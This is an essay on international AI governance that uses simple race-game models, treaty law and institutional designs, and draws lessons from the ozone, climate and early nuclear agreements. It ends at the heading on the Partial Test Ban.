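# International Institutions for Governing AI: Summits, Treaties, Scientific Panels and the Role of Evidence of Harm

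## Why states make agreements about a dangerous technology, and what forms these take

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work governments do together to manage the technology, through summits, declarations, treaties, expert panels and technical standards. Most of it is recent and little of it has legal force. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted one on AI ethics in 2021. A further wave of non-binding texts began in 2022, when generative AI caught the public's attention (Villalobos and Maas, 2024, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024.

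*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects the usual reasons for thinking that it is not enough for each government to regulate the companies in its own country. The supply chain for AI hardware runs through many countries, so no single government can easily check who is complying with a limit. Harm from AI can cross borders. And a government that fears falling behind its rivals may neglect safety.

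### Who pays for restraint

A state that holds back a profitable but dangerous technology bears all the losses itself, in income and perhaps in military lead. Everyone benefits from the smaller chance of disaster, including neighbours that held nothing back. Each government therefore does best by carrying on while the others show restraint, which economists call free-riding.

In a simple example, two equal states each choose to restrain or to race. Leaving harm aside, each gets a payoff of 2 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. But if either state races, both also bear an expected loss L, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its damage, here 10. A 5% chance of disaster makes L = 0.5, and a 20% chance makes it 2.

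| Choices | No harm | 5% risk (L = 0.5) | 20% risk (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races, one restrains | 3 to the racer, 0 to the other | 2.5 to the racer, −0.5 to the other | 1 to the racer, −2 to the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 0.5 each | −1 each |

At 5%, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. A state that races gets 2.5 instead of 2 if the other restrains, and 0.5 instead of −0.5 if the other races. So both race and get 0.5 each, when they could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. A promise to restrain gives little assurance, since each state gains by breaking it.

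At a 20% risk, a state does better to restrain if the other restrains (a payoff of 2 against 1) and to race if the other races (−1 against −2). Neither side wants to break a pact that the other is keeping, but mutual racing is also stable, and the states may end up in either outcome. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The switch to this game comes at L = 1, a 10% risk.

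Much of the disagreement over whether states can agree to limit AI is about which of these games they are in. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models two parties deciding whether to let AI systems design their own successors, and finds that the game they are in depends on the size of the risk and on whether a second racer adds to it. Suppose two tenants share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is lighting candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy candles too, because a second set doesn't change whether the house burns. Both would be far safer if neither lit any, but neither gains by being the only one to stop.

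The two-state example has the same feature. The loss L is the same whether one state races or both do, so if the other state races, racing too always gains a state 1, however large L is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this point to challenge the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A larger nuclear disaster makes a first strike less attractive, because the victim can strike back. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so a larger catastrophe does not make a state more willing to wait.

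That conclusion assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If the losses add up instead, so that two racers cause 2L, restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does once L is above 1. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents an in-between model, in which a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses keeps some chance of winning safely. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas make a joint pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing against a rival that races makes sense only above about 8.9 times. Between those figures, pausing makes sense for a state only if it trusts the other to pause too.

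### Why evidence has to be shared, and why it is still not enough

States act on their own estimates of risk. Suppose one government puts the chance of disaster at 20% and another puts it at 5%. The less worried government will race to develop the technology whatever the other does. The more worried government can predict this and would do worse by holding back alone, so it races too, even though it thinks the race is a terrible mistake.

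Alarming results that a government keeps secret therefore do little for cooperation, because they change one side's belief without changing the outcome. Evidence helps more when several states accept it and each knows that the others do. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis that describes shared scientific understanding as a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. The two-state game gives a possible reason for this.

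States that agree about the danger still need to trust each other, and the example shows how much. Let p be the probability one state assigns to the other restraining itself. Restraint then yields 2p − L(1 − p) on average, and racing yields 2p + 1 − L, so restraint is better only if p × L is greater than 1. At a 20% risk of disaster, a state must be more than 50% confident that its rival will restrain itself. At a 50% risk, it must be more than 20% confident. Stronger evidence of danger reduces the trust needed but doesn't eliminate it. Even if racing made the disaster certain, a state more than 90% sure that its rival would race would race too.

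Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, matters because it raises p. Verification alone cannot sustain an agreement in the 5% case, where a state does better by cheating and an inspector could only report it. The states would also need penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs.

Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out some features of real governments, including elections that reward short-term choices and differing beliefs about the danger. They expect a pause to become harder as more states join the race. They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, and point to expert statements, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023. These are signs of concern, but they are weaker evidence that any government would give up an advantage,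 since signing a declaration requires so little of a government.

### From declaration to binding law

The declaration is the weakest form of agreement. States often choose the word to show that they are stating aims without accepting a legal duty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example. But a declaration is binding if the parties meant it to be, as with the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty. A government that ignores a non-binding declaration may be embarrassed, but it does not break the law.

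The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 contains most of the rules for making treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording, and governments then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet make a state a party, but the state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. By ratifying, the state consents to be bound by the treaty. The gap between signing and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary legislation.

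Even then, the treaty may not be in force. A treaty usually enters into force, meaning it becomes law for the states that have consented to it, only after a fixed number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require particular kinds of state to be among them. If the treaty does not specify a requirement, every negotiating state must consent first. The Vienna Convention itself did not enter into force until January 1980, more than ten years after it was concluded.

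A state that objects to part of a treaty can sometimes join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions for that state alone. A state cannot make a reservation that the treaty forbids or that conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations bring in hesitant states, but they leave members with different obligations.

The most important rule for a dangerous technology is that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A state can therefore lawfully stay out and still benefit from other states' restraint. Members can often leave, either on the terms the treaty sets or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw without that consent only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

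Negotiators who cannot yet agree on detailed limits often turn to a framework convention, which sets aims, bodies and procedures and leaves detailed obligations for later. A later treaty, called a protocol, adds those obligations, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol did for the ozone layer. States ratify it separately, so a country can join the framework without ever accepting the detailed obligations. This approach is attractive for AI because governments can start work while the evidence is still thin. Villalobos and Maas favour framework conventions but warn that many have proved ineffective. They recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and, on the issues where states already agree, firm duties and means of implementation from the start.

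### Consensus and the single objector

Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Talks that touch on security usually work by consensus instead. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, explain that consensus means the absence of a formal objection, so a state can let a text pass while recording that it rejects certain paragraphs. In environmental treaty bodies, the presiding officer judges from delegates' stated views whether consensus exists, according to InforMEA, an information service on those treaties.

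Requiring consensus gives a text legitimacy but also gives every participant something close to a veto. The Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked forum in Geneva that works by consensus, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. The last treaty it negotiated was the 1996 ban on nuclear tests, which supporters had to take to the UN General Assembly for a vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria also blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons, at its final conference. The General Assembly then adopted the text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

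A majority vote can adopt a treaty over a state's objection, but it can't bind that state. In 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, but no state that possesses such weapons had taken part in the negotiations. A majority could likewise write rules for AI without the few countries that build the most capable models, but it could not make the rules apply to those countries.

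### Seven models of institution

A permanent body can be set up with or without a treaty. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review by Maas and Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models according to what the body would do.

| Model | Function | Existing example | A difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Gives governments a common account of the evidence, without making rules | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Companies hold much of the data, and experts disagree about some risks |
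| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states converge on a response | The G7 group of large advanced economies | Broad groups move slowly and settle for weak texts |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Monitors compliance and limits dangerous activity | International Atomic Energy Agency | States may refuse such close oversight |
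| Stabilisation and emergency response | Watches for weak points, warns of emergencies and coordinates the response | Financial Stability Board | Help may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
| International joint research | Pools money and talent for a common project | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Shared access to advanced models could lead to leaks |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Brings a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Wider access may spread dangerous uses |

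Each institutional model affects a different part of the two-state game. A scientific panel can bring two estimates of L closer together. Inspectors give each side more reason to trust the other. A body that shares benefits raises the payoff from restraint, which may matter most to states with little hope of winning a race. One organisation can combine several of these functions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does by inspecting nuclear facilities and running a bank of nuclear fuel. If an institution performs only one function, the states may keep racing even if it performs that function well.

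### Evidence, competition and security

Governments rarely join or refuse an agreement for a single reason, but three motives are common. One is evidence of harm, meaning documented damage, or measured signs of coming damage, that several states accept as real. This evidence affects the loss L. It also tends to arrive late, which creates what writers on AI policy call the evidence dilemma: governments that act early have to rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late.

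Competition affects the rewards for racing, such as markets, investment and prestige. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind were driven to develop unsafely, in a game that made the temptation strong. Unsafe development brought a higher reward in every round, even when both players chose it. Racing could leave both players worse off only because of the accumulated risk of losing everything. On the paper's figures, once that risk passed about 13%, two players who were always unsafe did worse than two who were always safe.

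Competition can also bring states into an agreement. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues under which members would restrict trade in AI with countries that fail to meet common safety standards. Under another proposal, by Eoghan Stafford and Trager, the leading state would share its technology with states too far behind to catch up if they leave the race. Such arrangements create a bloc whose members get benefits that outsiders do not, so a country may join for the chips or the training while caring little about the risk.

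The security motive is the fear of what a rival could do with an advantage, and in the game it explains why the state left behind gets 0. Ebo and Prizeman call security the fundamental concern of states and attribute the preference for consensus in disarmament talks to it. This fear can favour a pact when both sides fear the same accident or war. It can also make a pact fail if states object to the inspections needed to make it credible, because an inspector who can confirm that a rival's laboratory is keeping the rules may also learn about its research.

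## The ozone and climate treaties

Military fears played little part in the treaties on the ozone layer and the climate, so these cases show fairly clearly how evidence of harm and commercial competition affect what states will sign. In both cases, long-lived gases from one country harm people in others. Both efforts began with a framework convention and international teams of scientists. States then phased out nearly all the main chemicals that destroy ozone, but global emissions of greenhouse gases kept growing.

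### From a hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers began using in the 1930s, first in refrigerators and later in spray cans, foams, air conditioning and electronics. They are not flammable or toxic, and they barely react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability makes CFCs a threat to ozone. CFCs survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a chain reaction that can continue for decades.

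Americans and Europeans reacted very differently to the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, as Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a US Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half anyway, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs from most spray cans. European voters were less worried, and Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs. European governments settled for voluntary codes. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost the Americans almost nothing, and the talks stalled.

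The negotiators could agree only on a framework, which they adopted on 22 March 1985. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, commits the parties to research, monitoring and the exchange of information. It also requires them to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, but sets no limit on any chemical.

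Weeks later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) that the British team had hesitated to publish its evidence of this "ozone hole" because the figures seemed too fantastic. He added that American and Japanese satellites had not alerted scientists to the loss because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below model predictions.

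Serious negotiations on a protocol began in December 1986, with the United States seeking a 95% cut and the European Community a freeze. US officials who opposed controls nearly undid the American position by suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The suggestion drew ridicule, the Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action, and President Reagan backed the negotiators. On 16 September 1987, a conference of more than sixty countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

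### What governments knew when they signed

Writers disagree about whether evidence or precaution led to the Montreal Protocol, and the dates mostly support precaution. According to Benedick, when the treaty was negotiated, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a slight fall, although the theory implied a rise. Most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes.

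In 1986, a review by about 150 scientists from several countries concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. Governments therefore had a well-studied mechanism and a forecast that many experts shared, along with an alarming observation whose cause was still disputed. As the political scientist DeSombre points out, they also did not know what action would cost. The protocol's preamble calls its limits "precautionary measures".

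The research institute IISD, in *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, says the discovery of the ozone hole spurred on the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein quotes a judgement that the discovery "dramatically transformed" the politics of the talks. That could well be true even though scientists had not settled the cause, because a hole the size of the United States is frightening and easy to picture. But Sunstein also lists the Ozone Trends Panel's report among the findings that helped lead to the protocol, although the report appeared six months after the signing.

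This report settled the matter in March 1988. The panel, which NASA had set up, re-examined all the earlier measurements and added those from an expedition that flew over Antarctica during the final talks. It found that ozone had declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and related chemicals had caused the Antarctic collapse. The models behind the treaty had predicted neither result.

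The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, so many governments ratified it with much better evidence than they had when they signed. The parties had agreed to the first limits, a 50% cut, before there was proof of harm. Because of the later proof, they replaced that cut in London in 1990 with a complete phase-out by 2000.

If governments had waited, they might have had little warning. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone, and ozone began to collapse only after chlorine passed 2 parts per billion. This is a case of the evidence dilemma, because the damage became measurable after the world had released enough CFCs to cause it, and those chemicals would stay in the atmosphere for decades.

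### How the protocol works

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 1990) limited each country's CFC consumption to its 1986 level from July 1989, 80% of that level from July 1993, and 50% from July 1998. The last cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Similar limits applied to production, and a separate freeze covered halons, which are used in fire extinguishers.

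The treaty multiplies the quantity of each chemical by its "ozone depleting potential", a measure of how much ozone it destroys, and adds up the results. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that produces 100 weighted units, imports 20 and exports 50 consumes 70. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If 10 of those 50 units went to such countries, its consumption would be 80, and the extra 10 would count against its own allowance.

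The treaty also required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. Non-members that could show they were observing the limits anyway were exempt, so the restrictions targeted only free-riders.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits this threat with much of the treaty's success and says that members never had to carry it out. The threat was believable because members had their own reason to impose a ban, since production could otherwise move to countries with no limits. A further proposal to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them proved impractical.

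Developing countries had a different complaint. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. The protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay each limit by ten years. It was vague about money, promising only to "facilitate" aid. An amendment in 1990 created the Multilateral Fund, which pays these countries' costs of compliance. By July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund.

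Expert panels review the science, the technology and the economics at least every four years, and the parties can respond by tightening the limits on chemicals already covered. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, though the original rules also required that majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision binds every party six months after notification, including those that voted against it, with no new ratification. New treaty obligations usually need each state's consent, but a state that joins this treaty agrees in advance that it can be outvoted. Larger changes, such as creating the fund, still require an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

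The parties had adjusted and amended the protocol seven times by 1998, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to over 90. In its 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Costs, benefits and DuPont

Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even without an international agreement. Sunstein compares a contemporary US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate for the ozone protocol with estimates for the 1997 climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, that draw on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

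| Treaty | US benefits if all parties comply | US benefits if only the US complies | US costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | 3,575 | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) | 12 | 0 | 325 |

On these figures, the United States would gain about $65 for every dollar it spent on controlling CFCs alone, and about $170 if the other parties joined in. The benefits of controls exceeded their costs whatever other countries did, so this was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The EPA expected 50% of the ozone layer to be gone by 2100 with no controls, and 49% with controls in the United States alone, since other countries' emissions would keep growing. With the protocol, it expected a loss of 1.2%.

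Almost all the estimated benefit came from avoided deaths, more than five million of them from skin cancer by 2165, so the total depends heavily on how one values lives far in the future. The EPA may also have wanted the treaty to look good. Even so, the President's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion, and its study settled the argument inside the Reagan administration. The costs were so low that the treaty would have been justified even if the benefits were a small fraction of the estimate.

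DuPont and the other American producers changed sides before the final negotiations. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. Sunstein finds the reasons unclear but mentions progress on substitutes, worries about public relations, and the low profitability of CFCs. American companies had lost much of the aerosol market at home and probably expected to beat foreign rivals in selling replacements. European officials suspected that the American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

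Some progress on substitutes helped win industry's consent to the treaty, which then brought about most of the remaining progress. Benedick says that the treaty set targets beyond the best technology then available, and that it made research into alternatives profitable by guaranteeing that the CFC market would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. The telephone company AT&T helped develop a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit. Costs were lower than forecast.

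### Climate: stronger evidence, weak commitments

Benedick also helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the summer of 1987, when climate assessments came from a small group of largely self-selected scientists, he suggested that the United States propose a larger body under intergovernmental control. Some officials who usually opposed environmental measures liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, which environmental groups feared. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988.

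The IPCC, to which the UN's scientific panel on AI is now often compared, assesses published research and does none of its own. Scientists write long reports, which experts and governments review. Government delegates then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with lead authors present to check that each sentence agrees with the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without going through each line. The procedure is slow and lets a government press for softer wording in the summary, but a government that has approved the text cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. Benedick, who was not a neutral judge, thought by 2005 that the scientists had largely resisted political influence.

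The panel's findings became steadily firmer, from a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995 to "unequivocal" human-caused warming in 2021. If shared evidence were enough to make countries commit to more, their commitments should have grown stronger over the same period.

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. It left out binding limits on emissions because the United States resisted them. This was much the same compromise as in the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone, and almost every state joined the climate convention.

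States adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. It required industrialised countries to bring their combined emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, but required no cuts from developing countries. Many of the national targets were easier to meet than they looked. Russia only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and by 1997 they had already fallen 30% below it as its economy shrank. Much of Germany's fall in emissions came from the collapse of East German industry.

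The Kyoto Protocol would have required the United States to make a real cut in emissions, of 7%. In July 1997, before the treaty had a final text, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States.

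Kyoto's penalties were also weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But as Barrett points out, that country would also be negotiating its next limit, and could insist on a generous one as a condition of staying. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 25% above the 1990 level, against a target of 6% below, and it withdrew from the protocol in 2012. The industrialised countries that stayed in met their first targets on paper, some by buying credits from elsewhere.

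The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers both rich and poor countries, but each country chooses its own target. Countries must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, though they have no legal duty to meet the target. The agreement therefore gives a government little assurance that others will act if it does, as Barrett argued in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (Inside Climate News, 2021). The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

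### Why the results differed

Sunstein thinks that costs and benefits explain most of the difference, and for the United States this is persuasive. The country led on ozone under a Republican president with little interest in the environment, but held back on climate under a Democratic one whose vice-president, Al Gore, was a prominent campaigner on the issue. Nordhaus and Boyer published their exact figures in 2000, three years after the Senate's climate vote, so those figures cannot have decided it. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of high costs and low benefits.

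The problem with this explanation is that a treaty's benefits depend on its design. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. The estimate is low partly because Kyoto exempted the countries whose emissions were growing fastest and required only small cuts from the rest. This is a reason to reject Kyoto, but it does not show that a broader treaty would have been a bad bargain. Sunstein himself believes a well-designed treaty would be in the world's interest.

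Another common explanation is that ozone involved fewer parties. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, gives the limited number of stakeholders as one reason for success. The number of states doesn't explain the difference, because both problems need nearly every country's cooperation and nearly every country joined both framework conventions. The number of companies is a better explanation. CFCs went into thousands of products, but relatively few chemical companies made them, so governments could control the supply at its source, whereas greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms, forests and factories. The environmental lawyer Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, argues that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how much more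 the world must do about it.

Substitutes matter for a similar reason. The companies that made CFCs were well placed to make the replacements, so a ban could raise their profits, whereas coal companies have no such advantage in solar power. A coal-fired power station also lasts 40 or 50 years, so replacing it early is expensive even when something cheaper exists. But substitutes cannot explain the timing of the ozone treaty, because governments set the targets before industry could meet them.

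Barrett stresses the remaining difference, which is that Montreal had trade measures and Kyoto didn't. The treaties differed in participation and compliance as he would predict. Trade measures and the fund help explain why reluctant countries joined Montreal, but trade measures don't explain why the United States wanted an ozone treaty, or why it and others cut CFCs before the treaty required it. Montreal's enforcement was also uneven. Victor argued in 2000 that the treaty's own procedures could handle only relatively minor violations, and that harder cases depended on sanctions from outside the treaty.

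Copying the trade ban for climate would be difficult. Customs officers can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but making two identical steel bars may have caused very different emissions, depending on how each factory got its electricity. A ban based on those emissions would resemble the ban on goods made with CFCs that Montreal's experts found impractical. A harsh ban on trade with a large emitter could also start a trade war and hurt the countries imposing it, which makes the threat of a ban less credible.

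Industrial gases called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) allow a better test, because the harm is climate change but the industry resembles the one that made CFCs. HFCs replaced CFCs in many uses. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Kyoto Protocol covered them under the same emissions targets as carbon dioxide. Barrett suggested in 2008 that a separate agreement on the Montreal model might control such gases better. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a very similar arrangement, the Kigali Amendment. It sets binding schedules for rich and poor countries to reduce HFCs, gives poor countries later dates and support from the Multilateral Fund, and limits trade with non-parties.

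States adopted the Kigali Amendment less than a year after the Paris Agreement, with the same evidence about warming. At Kigali, they accepted binding cuts to gases made by a few chemical producers, for which substitutes were expected soon and a working treaty already existed. For carbon dioxide, they still accepted only targets that each country set for itself.

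## Nuclear agreements after accidents and near misses

Fear of a rival's military lead shaped nearly every negotiation over nuclear technology, but played little part in the ozone and climate talks. Nuclear agreements also tended to follow sudden events, with delays ranging from a few months to more than a decade.

| Event | Agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | Baruch Plan, proposed June 1946 | 10 months, but the plan failed |
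| Bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | International Atomic Energy Agency, July 1957 | 12 years |
| Fallout from the Castle Bravo test, 1954 | Partial Test Ban, August 1963 | 9 years |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963, and Partial Test Ban, August 1963 | 8 and 9 months |
| First Chinese nuclear test, October 1964 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | Nearly 4 years |
| Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | No treaty | – |
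| Chernobyl disaster, April 1986 | Notification convention, September 1986 | 5 months |

### The Baruch Plan

After August 1945, no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed to take part.

The American proposal to this commission grew out of a report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The consultants thought inspecting national nuclear programmes would not be enough, so they wanted an international authority to own all uranium mines and carry out all nuclear work with military uses. States could still run power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single state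 would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose largely because Congress would accept him, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. It left mining and refining to private companies supervised by the authority. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only later.

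The order of the steps mattered because the United States could have read the survey and then abandoned the plan, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secret research and its unknown uranium reserves, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

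Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the United States then had such weapons. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

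Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet weaknesses. Many American officials had little enthusiasm for the plan because they wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for many years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

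Fischer (1997), in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, cites a report that the destruction of Hiroshima greatly shook Stalin. Two weeks later, Stalin put the head of the secret police in charge of the Soviet bomb programme. In the two-state game, evidence of harm raises the expected loss L from a race. Hiroshima raised L, but it also showed how much a state could gain from having the bomb and how exposed it would be if only its rival had one.

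### Help in return for inspection

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower made a less ambitious proposal for an agency that would collect nuclear material from the states that had it and distribute it for peaceful use. He thought this could begin before states agreed on a worldwide system of inspection. Governments approved the agency's statute in October 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in July 1957.

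The statute offered countries nuclear fuel, equipment and training through the agency if they let inspectors check that none of it served a military purpose. These checks, called safeguards, mainly covered individual plants and shipments of fuel, so a government could accept them without opening its whole territory to inspectors, which the Baruch Plan would have required.

No accident prompted the agency's creation, and at first it did little. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 to the proposed bank of nuclear material, but the Soviet Union pledged only 50 kg and Britain only 20 kg. Fischer, who worked for the agency from the start, recalls that for several years it "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

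The agency became more important later. According to Fischer, governments with advanced nuclear industries kept it at a distance while things went well and gave it more to do after failures such as the Chernobyl disaster and the discovery in 1991 of Iraq's secret weapons programme. This is a reason to set up an institution, even a weak one, before there is strong evidence of harm, because it will already have staff, members and a legal basis when governments become willing to act.

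### The hotline

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their leaders had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, which sometimes delayed messages by many hours. President Kennedy received contradictory letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and had to guess what the Soviet government intended.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union quickly set up a direct link between their governments (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The United States proposed it on 12 December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and they signed an agreement on 20 June. The link, a pair of teletype machines, began working on 30 August. The same idea had been suggested in 1958 without success. The crisis had since frightened both governments, and a hotline did not require either to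 disarm or admit inspectors.

A hotline can be used to make threats as well as to offer reassurance. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. In one, the Soviet premier threatened military action, and President Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet towards Syria. Neither side had used the line in the tense weeks before the war. These limits also apply to the US–China alert channel on AI, for which the hotline is an obvious precedent.

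### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban

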